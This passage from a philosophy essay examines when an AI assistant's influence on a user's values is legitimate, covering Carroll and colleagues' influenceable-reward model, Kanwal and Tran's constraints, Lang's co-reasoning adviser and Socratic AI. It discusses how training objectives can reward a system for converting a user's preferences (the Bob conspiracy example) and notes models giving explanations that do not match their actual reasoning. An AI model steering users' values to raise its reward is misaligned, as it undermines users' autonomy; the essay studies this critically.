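Requiring authorisation beforehand rules out too much, since friends don't ask permission before they argue. It also can't cover changes that nobody can preview, such as what a year abroad will do to an accountant who agrees to go. Yet an assistant that influences her values may meet this requirement because she once ticked a box asking for help with "work-life balance". One reader described a worse problem, in which a gentle person is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He accepts, which makes him slightly more willing to take the next pill, and so on. He authorises every step, but before the first pill he would have been horrified by the result.

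The test of reversibility is close to Ammann's own view. It works while a change is under way, when the accountant can fly home or stop seeing her friend. Once the change is complete, she has no wish to reverse it, so being able to reverse it gives her little protection. She also can't stop a process she hasn't noticed. In other cases the test is too strict. A reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Residential treatment for addiction might be an example, if the patient has agreed to let the staff keep him there for the first week. Ammann took this objection seriously but was wary of appealing to what a person's wiser future self would accept, since there may be several such selves and nobody can consult them. She accepts that her standard would generally forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful.

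The accountant is glad a year later in all four versions, so later approval doesn't distinguish between them. Successful influence tends to produce approval whatever methods it uses.

The last test, whether other influences stayed available, explains much of what is wrong with the propaganda. But a nun who enters an enclosed convent cuts herself off from most other influences, and few of us would call her faith illegitimate for that reason. The test also doesn't account for timing. The accountant's old mentor, who loves the profession, could have phoned on any of those bad evenings, but unlike the assistant, he didn't know they were bad.

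Requiring an influence to pass all six tests would rule out the friend's, because the friend never had permission, while requiring only one would allow the propaganda, because the accountant endorses it afterwards. It seems more sensible to set a stricter standard when whoever is behind the influence has more power over the person and a reason to use it. Nobody planned the influence that the town abroad had on the accountant, and her friend had to compete with other friends. The assistant talks to her every day, can detect when she is tired, and follows settings that its developer can change for millions of people at once. This approach also partly answers the objection about social groups, because most groups would only have to meet a lenient standard, while the cult and the assistant would have to meet a stricter one.

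### Whose preferences should the assistant serve?

None of these tests is easy to turn into software. Developers usually train a system to maximise a score that reflects what someone prefers at a particular time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developer had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly and was happy about it.

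Engineers often model such a system as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function Rθ, so the same person can score the same action differently in different states of mind. The system's actions can change θ as well as s. A developer could keep a single reward function by treating θ as part of the world's state, but the most natural way to do this scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is already a choice about which of her preferences count.

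In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. His two selves score the actions like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob applies his scores to the other's situation too. Ordinary Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them. What the system should do depends on which Bob's scores it adds up. These are the totals for three steps, starting with ordinary Bob:

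| Whose scores count | Training that resembles this | Doing nothing | Showing the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | Human ratings of a finished answer or conversation | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | Learning what a user wants once, then training on that | 30 | −300 |

In the first row, converting Bob loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each of the other two. If people rate the system only at the end, conversion is even more attractive, because the Bob who objected no longer has a say. Which row a training method matches depends on simplifying assumptions. For instance, Carroll and colleagues note that if a step is a whole reply, the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings looks more like judging each reply by the user's current preferences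 and ignoring the future. That isn't safe either, because a reader may want the clickbait now even though it will erode her trust in everything the system shows her later.

Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences can entrench them, even though it looks like the safest option. If he starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he returns to his ordinary self, it converts him again. Asking him periodically what he wants wouldn't help, because he would ask for more of the same.

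Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to take up poetry, but once he does, he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted to be a poet. An assistant told to respect a person's current values may therefore still change them.

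Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. The system may take a course of action only if every self it could bring about rates that course at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these courses, it chooses one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

In Bob's case, each showing lowers ordinary Bob's score by 110 points compared with doing nothing, so he vetoes any plan that includes one. Doing nothing is always acceptable because it is the baseline. Any other plan needs every self's approval, and a more capable assistant could bring about more selves, each with a veto. This objective selects the default action in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues solve. In the fifth, Charlie drinks less water than he means to, and the objective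 permits the assistant to make him anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more. They mark this result as hard to assess. It seems that even a unanimous vote among a person's selves can fail to account for how the assistant changed him.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar point by applying Bob's numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she feels energised and starts to want nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of converting Bob, though others would say that the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. But the two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no formula that uses only the scores can treat them differently. The cases differ in how each change happens and what it does to the person, which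 Ammann's account addresses. A developer could try to add those facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could include everything relevant.

### Limits on how an assistant may change preferences

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) add some of the missing structure, and Tomašev and colleagues built on their ideas to model whole populations. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for making alignment trivial, since doing nothing always qualifies. Their explanation, that inaction leaves preferences unchanged, is slightly wrong. People's preferences also change without an assistant, and inaction qualifies only because ParetoUD compares it with itself. But Kanwal and Tran are still right that a criterion under which an assistant should usually stay silent is little use to someone who wants help.

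They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. The woman with the pledge might want a holiday this month, treat the transfers as a way of doing good, think of herself as someone who keeps her word, and value benevolence. The assistant should promote her well-being within constraints on how it may change these layers:

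- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she isn't too dissatisfied with how things went, judging by the preferences she has then.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the assistant.
- Epistemic integrity: errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't increase on average.
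- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as judging by Bob's preferences at the end. Once Bob is a believer he has no regrets, so his dissatisfaction is zero and the conversion satisfies the constraint. The constraint could even encourage steering. If ordinary Bob is disappointed with his life and the assistant can't improve it, the assistant can still meet the limit by giving him preferences that his life already satisfies. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could instead require endorsement over a longer window. That would help against a sudden conversion late in the period, but someone the assistant changed early on would still approve for most of the window.

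The other constraints may catch only some of what this one misses. Epistemic integrity should catch Bob's case, because conspiracy theories are mostly false, but every argument in the accountant's case is true. Her inner coherence may even improve, because she no longer feels torn between promotion and her family. Measured conflict falls whichever side she gives up, so the drop doesn't show whether she resolved the conflict or the assistant removed one side of it.

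The remaining option is bounded influence. For each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and her expected preferences under the baseline. They set one limit on that distance at any step and another on its sum over time. They describe the first limit as a cap on the speed of change, but their definition actually caps how far she can ever be from the baseline. It therefore blocks slow steering past that point, but it also blocks slow learning. Even a small permanent difference will eventually exceed the limit on the sum. If the assistant had suggested the year abroad and she had come home with new priorities, the constraint would count that change in the same way as one produced by well-timed arguments.

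The measure also uses averages, so it can miss large changes. Suppose that without the assistant's influence, a woman would accept half of its suggestions to donate. With that influence, she is equally likely to end up accepting nine in ten or one in ten. Her expected rate is still one half, so the measured distance is zero, although the assistant is certain to have changed her a great deal. Comparing the full distribution of outcomes would detect this change.

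Kanwal and Tran leave open the limits, the measures and the choice of baseline, though they suggest that for an educational assistant the baseline might be a human tutor. They accept that comparing someone with how she would have been without the assistant works badly if she was heading towards addiction or violence. They also think requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. The tests were meant to settle these judgements about legitimacy, but the formal framework mainly shows a developer where to make them.

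### Is steering worse than entrenchment?

Doing harm usually seems worse than allowing it. Pushing a stranger into a river, for example, is worse than failing to pull him out. If steering someone's values is like pushing, and entrenching them is like failing to help, an assistant that is unsure should prefer to leave people as they are. Steering may also lead a person to serve someone else's purposes, while entrenchment at least leaves her with values that were once hers.

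However, entrenching someone's values often involves action. An assistant that filters out articles critical of charities, or sends a monthly reminder of the pledge, acts on the user as much as one that argues against the pledge. We wouldn't call hiding a letter from its owner an omission. An assistant can also steer by omission, as when it never mentions the hospice and the woman's loyalty to it fades. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore doesn't match the distinction between steering and entrenchment.

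Kanwal and Tran's measure of influence treats holding back a change in someone's values the same as pushing it further. Suppose a woman's commitment to giving, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 through her own experience. An assistant that keeps it at 0.7 and one that pushes it down to 0.3 have both moved her 0.2 from where she would have been. This seems right as a measure of influence, though not necessarily of wrongdoing, since the assistants may have used very different methods.

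Daily use also makes it harder to say what counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of inaction, which they admit can be hard to specify. A news feed has to show something, so their clickbait example treats ordinary news as the default, a choice they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. An assistant that answers twenty questions a day has the same problem, because every list it gives has to put something first. After several years, even switching the assistant off wouldn't show what the user would have been like without it.

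The assistant's role may be a better guide to which omissions count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social roles, which everyone with a stake in them should negotiate and agree on. A doctor who keeps quiet about a better treatment wrongs her patient, while a stranger on the train who knows about it probably doesn't. An assistant that only converts currencies has no duty to ask whether its user still believes in her pledge, but one that plans her budget and reminds her of her commitments has a much better reason to ask, because it already influences whether she keeps them.

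Steering someone's values still differs from failing to prompt her to reflect on them. An assistant can refrain from pushing its user towards any particular value, but it can't raise every consideration that might change her mind, and she would soon stop using one that tried. The duties not to steer her and not to obstruct her reflection can therefore be equally strict, since both require only restraint, but a duty to prompt reflection has to be limited. If the woman's assistant makes the transfers and never asks about them, it has done less wrong than one that sets out to talk her out of giving. If it hides the case against the pledge from her, it is obstructing her reflection and no longer has that excuse.

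## Telling a change of mind from a lapse

An assistant that reminds a woman of her pledge to give has good reason to ask whether she still believes in it, but her answer may not settle the matter. If she says she no longer sees giving as a duty, she may have changed her mind, or she may be excusing a lapse. This is Lang's anchoring problem. An adviser that always holds her to her earlier values will miss real changes, while one that always defers to her will indulge her lapses and whims, so Lang wants the adviser to talk through doubtful changes with her.

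### The vegetarian and her host

Lang's adviser has one model of the user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be, and it gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. The second model also has to include how she wants to change. For example, someone who hopes to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through a better diet doesn't want to lose them in a month by any means available.

In his main example, a user is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser models her as a lapsed vegetarian who wants to return to the diet, so it reminds her of that ideal. She replies that she doesn't recognise herself in this description. She is denying that the ideal is hers. If she were only asking to set it aside for one evening, the adviser could agree without changing its model of her.

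Apart from a misunderstanding between the two, Lang sees three possible explanations. The table gives evidence for each, much of it from Lang, and shows how that evidence could mislead.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The record was wrong | She says she never held the ideal and can explain the mistake, for example that she gave up meat on her doctor's advice | Someone who is lapsing may also deny that she ever held it |
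| Her values have changed | She says she no longer holds the ideal, can say what changed, and feels distant from it | Someone who is lapsing can find a good excuse, and someone who has really changed may not know why |
| She is lapsing or doesn't know herself | She feels guilty or at odds with herself, and the change is sudden and convenient | People also feel guilty when they act on a new conviction |

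Lang expects it to be fairly easy to tell a wrong record from a real change if the user is honest and knows herself, because she will say either that she "never" held the value or that she "no longer" holds it. A lapse is harder to detect because she says the same things, but dishonestly or mistakenly.

Lang's hardest case is Giubilini and Savulescu's example of a utilitarian who gives up the theory after receiving advice she finds far too demanding. He is suspicious when someone moves from "I can't bear to live by this" to "this asks too much of anyone", because living up to one's values often feels unbearable at the time. But she might say the same words after realising that she never fully accepted utilitarianism, and he considers that a legitimate reason to revise the record.

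His list leaves out the possibility that the adviser itself changed her view, which he discusses separately as a problem of interference. Suppose the woman with the pledge stopped believing in it because her assistant kept listing the transfers as optional. She would sincerely say "no longer" and feel no guilt, and the assistant would correctly conclude from the evidence in the table that her values had changed. It would still need to review its own advice before treating the change as one she had made for herself.

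### Two perspectives in one person

Philosophers disagree about what happens in a lapse. Socrates denied that anyone knowingly acts against her better judgement, and his followers explain apparent cases as ignorance or compulsion. Donald Davidson thought people do it all the time, acting on reasons they themselves consider weaker. Lang bases his adviser on the modified version of Davidson's view in Callard's *Aspiration*.

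As Lang explains it, Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, someone has desires that she can't satisfy together. A visitor with one day in a town may have time only to go hiking or hear a great orchestra, but loving mountains doesn't count against loving Beethoven, so she can weigh the two and choose. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires oppose each other directly, and seeing the situation through one means losing sight of the other, much as a viewer can see a duck or a rabbit in the same drawing but not both at once.

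A person who lapses has an intrinsic conflict between a dominant evaluative perspective, which she endorses when she thinks about it, and a subordinate one, which she doesn't endorse but still feels. The taste of meat is no reason at all to eat it from the vegetarian's dominant perspective, but a perfectly good one from her subordinate perspective. Leaving taste out of her deliberation doesn't stop her from wanting the meat, so she can sincerely say that she knows better while she eats it.

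To apply this distinction, the adviser can check why the vegetarian wants the dish. If she wants to avoid hurting a host who has been kind to her, she is probably weighing two values she endorses, hospitality and concern for animals, which conflict only because of what the host happened to cook. The adviser can then rule out weakness of will and help her think about the choice. If she wants the dish because it smells wonderful, a lapse is more likely. She may have both reasons and find the first easier to mention.

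In an intrinsic conflict, Lang has the adviser support the dominant perspective by default, because the user has thought about it, endorsed it and aspires to live by it, and it has often long been part of her life and her sense of who she is. But this support isn't final, because the subordinate perspective may be the beginning of a new aspiration that she can't yet defend. If the dominant perspective always won, people could never outgrow the values that happened to become dominant first.

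An adviser built this way isn't neutral about how values change, and Lang argues that it can't be. If a user persuaded it to adopt a different theory of weakness of will, it would have used the old theory to approve the new one, and so would have undermined its own grounds for approving it. In a later paper, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) suggests that developers could disclose this commitment by advertising the product as "Callardian", with an explanation for non-specialists. A user who agreed with Socrates would then at least know that the software was judging her by a theory she didn't share.

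### Huckleberry Finn's guilt

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the men hunting for runaways. Huck believes he is doing wrong, and he feels guilty. Some philosophers call this inverse akrasia, because he acts against his better judgement, yet most of us think he does the right thing. An adviser that treated guilt as proof of a lapse would have told Huck he was failing to live up to his values, and might have helped him find the resolve to hand Jim over.

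Lang recognises the danger and treats guilt as only one piece of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. Guilt shows that a person has acted against a standard that still has some hold on her, but not that the standard is good or that she will still accept it next year. Since Lang's adviser works only from the user's own values, it couldn't have told Huck that his sympathy for Jim was wiser than his conscience. But it could have noticed that he kept protecting Jim and asked him why, which might have helped him take that sympathy seriously.

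People can feel bad about a decision they still stand by. Matthieu Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) that some values really do conflict, and that a person who acts on one still feels regret over the other, which may lead them to apologise or make amends. The vegetarian who eats the dish out of gratitude may regret it for the animal's sake, but if she refuses, she may regret disappointing her host. An adviser that treated regret as a sign of weakness would therefore see weakness in either choice.

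A clear conscience doesn't reliably show that someone has changed her mind either. She may feel no guilt about a lapse because she is good at making excuses, or because her assistant praises everything she does.

### Co-reasoning

Lang's solution is co-reasoning, a continuing dialogue in which the user and the adviser give each other reasons before the adviser revises its models. The user contributes what she knows from introspection and from her life outside the conversation. The adviser contributes its memory and its ability to compare her behaviour over long periods. Lang doesn't give a full set of rules for the dialogue, but he describes three norms.

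The first is consistency. If someone held a value last month, the adviser should expect her to hold it now unless something has changed. When she seems to have dropped it, a norm of mutual justification requires her to explain why she thinks her values have changed, and the adviser to explain any doubts it has. Her burden of proof is heavy when the change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated, and light when it is small and has an obvious cause.

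In the pledge case, the adviser might ask whether she used to regard giving as a duty, what she felt when it brought up the transfers, and whether she had ever kept an earlier commitment that seemed too demanding. If she describes the summer she spent nursing her father and feels no pull towards the old ideal, the adviser should revise its model of her aspirations. If she talks about the rent, becomes uncomfortable and says the pledge was always silly, it has some reason to wait before revising the model. It can only decline to change the model, and may not overrule or coerce her in either case.

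When the evidence doesn't show whether a person has changed their mind or lapsed, Lang would have the adviser leave its models as they are until it learns more. But the old ideal then continues to influence every answer, so in doubtful cases the adviser still stabilises the person's old values. It could instead mark the ideal as disputed and stop relying on it for a while.

Mutual justification also requires the adviser's stated reasons to be its real ones. Lang acknowledges that language models often give explanations that don't match how they produced their answers, though he points to recent tools for inspecting their internal workings. Until such tools work reliably, the user may be honestly explaining herself in response to doubts that the software generated only after producing its answer.

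### The burden of explaining oneself

It isn't obvious why anyone should have to justify a change of heart to a product. Lang replies that a user needn't defend her new values, only her claim that they have changed, although he admits that explaining the change will often mean defending the values. He also assumes that people adopt these advisers voluntarily. Someone who has asked to be questioned has little reason to object to it, and the adviser needs some information from her to guess what she wants.

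This defence works as long as her answer affects only the advice she gets. She can ignore the reminder and eat the dish. But if an assistant also orders her groceries or donates her money to charities, and it declines to revise its record, it may keep acting on a value she has disowned. It can reasonably do what she says while staying unsure about what she values.

Users may also refuse to take part. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* proposes a recommender system that questions people about what they want to want. The paper asks whether anyone would accept regular Socratic interrogation, given how used we are to software that never makes us stop and think. A tired user could give whatever explanation ended the conversation, and the adviser would record it as a considered change of mind.

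A more serious worry is that the burden of proof favours old values. It is sensible to presume that values last, because they usually do. But the adviser may have stored the vegetarian ideal after one enthusiastic conversation, or inferred it from her shopping, without asking her to justify it. She then needs a better reason to give up the ideal than she gave for adopting it. Lang could reduce this bias by having the adviser consider how well supported each value was when it was recorded.

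Focusing on abrupt changes also causes problems. Religious conversions and the effects of a bereavement can be both sudden and sincere. An assistant's influence would probably be gradual, and a view that shifts a little each week will seldom look abrupt enough to attract questions. Changes that the user can see would therefore get more scrutiny than those that she may not have noticed and the assistant may have caused.

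Queloz thinks the adviser's memory makes the dialogue unequal. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), his commentary on Lang's proposal, is a political critique of personalised advisers that emphasises differences in power. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz imagines the adviser telling a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that what she says now is an outlier. The adviser might be wrong, but she would find it hard to dispute such a memory. Lang accepts this description but thinks strong evidence should be hard to resist wherever it comes from. If 30 of her closest friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the same pattern in her own journals, she ought to find it hard to dismiss.

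The 132 occasions are strong evidence that the record was right, but much weaker evidence that she is lapsing now. Her earlier behaviour would look the same if she had really changed her mind last week, and any real change departs from the record when it begins. To tell a change from a lapse, the adviser would need to know whether she has renounced vegetarianism before and what happened afterwards. If she has renounced it six times and returned to it within days each time, a seventh renunciation is probably a lapse. If she has never renounced it before, the long record shows only that both changes and lapses of this kind are rare for her. Her friends would have another advantage, because they might know what happened to her last week, and the adviser's own reminders wouldn't have prompted what they remember.

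*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* also argues that personalisation turns structural injustices into individual problems of aspiration. This can happen when an adviser diagnoses a lapse. If a care worker on double shifts keeps losing her temper with her children, an adviser that compares her conduct with her ideal of patience will find a gap and suggest ways to be calmer, when the trouble may be her hours. Lang replies that whether someone sees such problems as merely personal depends on their own values, and that a politically minded user could use co-reasoning to become more politically aware. That is true, but a user who blames herself is the least likely to bring up her working conditions.

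Lang argues that his design would not let outside parties steer the user, because once the adviser is paired with her, it takes in information only from her. But the adviser starts out as an ordinary language model, and Lang says that training embeds values in such models. Those values could affect which explanations the adviser accepts.

Co-reasoning also favours people who are good with words. A barrister who has only lapsed can give a moving account of why she has outgrown her pledge, while someone who has really changed may manage only "it doesn't feel right any more". In Kelley and Riedl's tests, models gave in more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience, so a fluent story may well succeed even if it is untrue. Lang leaves for further work the case of users who have little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions.

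This difficulty would remain even if everyone were equally educated. Callard argues that aspiring people act for reasons they don't yet fully grasp, so someone in the middle of real moral growth may be unable to explain it. Huck, for example, could probably have given a better argument for returning Jim than for protecting him. An adviser could ask the person for fewer arguments and pay more attention to what she keeps doing over the following weeks, when the meat is no longer in front of her and she has nobody to please.

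### Predicting a decision and making it

Queloz's most fundamental objection is to predicting a person's values at all. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, he contrasts values with geography, where a model can use connections between facts to fill gaps in what it has learned. For example, if Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris. Values don't fit together so neatly, so when two of a person's commitments conflict, a model can't work out from the others which should take priority, and somebody has to judge which matters more in that situation.

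Queloz thinks only the person who is going to act can make this judgement. "What should I do?" can be an impersonal question about what all the relevant considerations favour, which a well-informed adviser might answer. But it can also be the question a person faces once she has that answer and must decide whether to act on it. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may know every consideration on both sides and still have to choose. Even if she resolved always to obey the software, she would still have to decide when and how to act.

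Even an accurate model of the user doesn't remove this problem. Lang quotes Queloz's complaint that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Muriel Leuenberger, another philosopher, argued that general moral advisers are better than personalised ones because such decisions are personal. Queloz develops her argument in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) and concludes that both kinds of adviser have fundamental limits.

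Lang replies that the objection works only against an adviser that dictates what the user aspires to or how she should act. Co-reasoning leaves the decision to her and even requires her to make it, since on Callard's account deliberation can't resolve an intrinsic conflict and the person has to choose a side. Lang agrees with Queloz that AI may help people bear the burden of making their own choices but shouldn't relieve them of it.

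This seems a good answer about her actions, but it creates a problem for the diagnosis. The adviser asks whether the vegetarian has changed her mind or is lapsing, as if one of these were already true. If her conflict is intrinsic and only a decision can settle it, neither may be true yet while she sits at the table, because she may still be deciding whether to go on being a vegetarian. More questions about her past wouldn't uncover the answer then, and the adviser would do better to ask what she wants to do about the ideal from now on.

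Forecasts can still be useful if she treats them as information. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* proposes software that would model one person's psychology and circumstances and simulate how that person might respond to a transformative choice. If it forecast that the vegetarian would be eating meat contentedly within five years, she might relax about the host's dish, or she might be dismayed and join a vegetarian cookery class. She can't learn from the forecast which response to have. The forecast might also come true because it leads her to conclude that giving up vegetarianism is inevitable.

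*AI-assisted rational decision-making* discusses someone who must choose between medicine and philosophy when neither is better overall. A conversation with an AI system might lead her to see that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others, and to commit to medicine for that reason. The paper raises the objection that if she takes her reason from the system, she is no longer the author of her decision. People often get their reasons from books and friends, so the source of a reason can't settle by itself whether the decision is hers. But if the system suggests a reason and later takes her repeating it as proof that her values have changed, it is counting its own suggestion as evidence from her.

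### Inferring values from a life's data

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed an adviser that follows changes in its user's values, but that adviser relies less on conversation. They argue that earlier designs, including Giubilini and Savulescu's from 2018, depend on values that the user can state for herself. People often don't know what they value until they have made a choice, and the choice may also shape the value. So people come to know themselves partly by drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, as an observant friend would.

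iSAGE, a hypothetical system proposed by Giubilini and colleagues, would learn from material that the user selected, such as her reflections on ethical questions, her social media posts and records of what she has done. It would describe the kind of person who makes the choices she has made, predict what that person would probably do next, and give its level of confidence. She could reject the description, and Giubilini and colleagues think that explaining why it doesn't fit would teach her something. The system could also correct for people's tendency to remember their past choices in a flattering light. It would help users who can't explain themselves well, since they wouldn't have to argue their case.

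But people's behaviour is just as ambiguous as what they say. Giubilini and colleagues describe Alex, who cares deeply about family and loyalty and calls her parents every week. She takes a job with long hours and frequent travel, and she visits home less often. iSAGE uses her calendar and email to detect a growing gap between her values and her conduct, and it suggests video calls before her trips. It also reports that, over the past year, family and loyalty have become less dominant among her values than career and success.

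If Alex still puts her family first, she is falling short of her values and the video calls may help. If career now matters more to her, she isn't falling short, and the reminders hold her to a value she has partly left behind. A third explanation is an extrinsic conflict, in which she values her family as much as ever but needs the salary. The dates of her visits fit all three. The developer also can't assume that a model would infer her values correctly, since the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested followed superficial features of a user's choices more often than the values behind them.

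Giubilini and colleagues leave it to Alex to judge whether the change fits the person she wants to be. They give no rule for when the system should accept a denial, and Lang's burden of proof is meant to supply one. They haven't built iSAGE, and they note that nobody has tested whether language models can give people this kind of self-knowledge. They also worry that an environmentalist who learns from the system that she has fallen well short of her own standards might become so discouraged that she gives up the cause, in which case the system would have turned a lapse into a change of mind.

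## Whether support for reflection can be neutral

Lang wants an adviser that questions a person about her values and leaves the decision to her. But the choice of question can influence her decision, even when the question contains no recommendation. If the assistant asks the woman with the pledge what her gifts have achieved, she will think about the people they helped. If it asks what she has gone without since January, she will think about the holiday.

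Whether an assistant can support reflection neutrally depends on what neutrality means:

- Neutrality of aim: the assistant isn't trying to bring the person to any particular value.
- Neutrality of effect: the person ends up with the values she would have had without the assistant.
- Procedural neutrality: the assistant applies the same rules to changes in opposite directions, so it questions someone who takes up a pledge as closely as someone who drops one.

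### Why every question has an effect

People can think about only a few things at a time, so asking about the holiday leaves less attention for the people the money helped. The assistant could ask about both, but one has to come first, and it will still leave out other questions. Saying nothing also has an effect, because the automatic transfers continue. Lang accepts that there is rarely, if ever, an unbiased way to convey an idea. He adds that an adviser with no influence would be useless to someone who wants help deciding.

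A developer could have the assistant ask its questions in random order, so that the effects of order roughly cancel out over thousands of users. But each user still hears only one order. If hearing the holiday question first persuaded a woman, asking someone else the other question first does not undo the effect on her. Randomising also does not make up for questions that nobody put on the list.

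Neutrality of aim is easier to achieve, because the developer only has to avoid giving the assistant values to steer users toward. Lang's adviser comes close to this. It would never tell a user what she ought to value, only what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, and she decides who that is. But neutrality of aim is a weak safeguard. The assistant that filed charity under "optional spending" had no view about charity, and it still weakened its user's conviction.

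Procedural neutrality is more useful because someone can check it, by giving an assistant mirror-image cases and comparing its responses. But a rule can treat opposite changes alike and still favour one side. If everyone who changes their mind has to explain why, a woman who drops her pledge to give to charity after reading a report on waste in charities will find this easier than one who takes up a pledge after her mother dies in a hospice. A developer who wants a fair procedure therefore has to make a non-neutral judgement about which burdens are fair.

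An assistant can still avoid aiming for a particular conclusion and apply the same rules in both directions. Its developer would have to admit that it influences people and look for ways its rules favour one side.

### Assistants that only ask questions

"Socratic" AI has the best claim to be neutral because it asks questions and recommends no values. Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* as an improvement on advisers that work out what follows from a user's chosen values. They object that such an adviser doesn't encourage the user to question her values, even though it looks neutral because the values are her own. She only has to accept or reject its conclusions, and people already reluctant to change their values may become more so once an apparently reliable machine has used them.

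In Lara and Deckers's design, the user answers a moral problem first, the assistant tests her answer, and she has the final word. The assistant compares her factual premises with the evidence, points out words she has used ambiguously, and looks for fallacies and inconsistencies. It tells her about the main theoretical positions on the issue and whether she has moved far from common sense or the law. It can also warn her that she is too tired or hungry to deliberate well. They want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values or ethical theories.

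Lang doubts that support for reflection can be neutral. In a footnote, he asks what would determine the assistant's questions and objections if it had no values. He suspects that neither Socrates nor an AI successor could be completely open. He prefers an adviser that works from the user's values to one that pretends to be open.

Parts of the design support his doubt. The assistant would tell a user who decides to give away half her income that most people disagree with her, but it might not tell that to a user who decides to give nothing. Lara and Deckers say that the system should only make people aware of common sense, not be biased towards it. Yet it warns only those who depart from the common view. They also criticise machines that make our moral decisions for us because such machines would prevent moral progress, and they give past views about slavery as an example. In 1750, their own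 assistant would have warned opponents of slavery more often than slave owners. A developer could correct this by having the assistant also tell users who hold the common view about the best objections to it.

The demand for consistency is harder to correct. Lara and Deckers argue that "it is good to be consistent" isn't a truth of logic, since someone who rejects it makes no logical error. They use this to argue that a computer can't make moral judgements, because it can't grasp why consistency matters. Yet their assistant presses users to be consistent. If a user defends one act because it makes everyone happier and another because it respects people whatever the consequences, the assistant asks her for a further criterion that reconciles the two. Someone who thinks, as Queloz does, that some values really conflict may feel pushed towards a tidier morality than she has reason to accept.

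A defender of Socratic AI can reply by separating values about how to think from values about how to live. Accuracy, clarity and valid reasoning are values of the first kind. A utilitarian and a Catholic can both accept them, and a person who asks for help with her thinking presumably accepts them already. On this view, the assistant relies on some values but is neutral between the answers that careful people might reach.

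This is a good reply to the suspicion that a Socratic assistant must be promoting a hidden doctrine. But standards of good thinking don't determine which question to ask next. Suppose the woman says that she gives because suffering is bad and she can prevent some of it. The assistant could ask why, given that principle, she stops at a tenth, which might lead her to give more or to drop the principle as too demanding. It could also ask whether the principle covers her father, which might lead her to spend more on his care. Both questions are fair tests of her consistency, so the assistant can't choose between them on logical grounds.

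Lara and Deckers describe an older teaching program that partly solved this problem. It was about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and others. Every so often, the program asked them whether his request to die should be accepted, then presented information and perspectives that might make them reconsider. Such a program is procedurally neutral about Cowart's request if it challenges both answers equally hard, though its makers still have to decide whom to interview.

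### What counsellors found

Genetic counsellors faced this problem decades before software developers did. They advise people about inherited conditions, often when a couple is deciding whether to have a child or continue a pregnancy. After the Second World War, many of them adopted a non-directive approach, giving information and support without recommending a choice. They wanted to respect their clients' autonomy and to distance their profession from eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Their neutrality about each decision therefore rested on a firm view that the client should make it.

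In 1991, the clinical geneticist Angus Clarke argued that this neutrality was an illusion, at least in prenatal testing. In his view, offering a test implies that accepting it would be sensible, and also hints at what the couple should do if the result is bad. A counsellor could choose every word carefully and still have this effect, because the clinic had already decided to offer the test. An assistant that asks its user whether she has reconsidered her pledge does something similar, because asking implies there might be a reason to reconsider.

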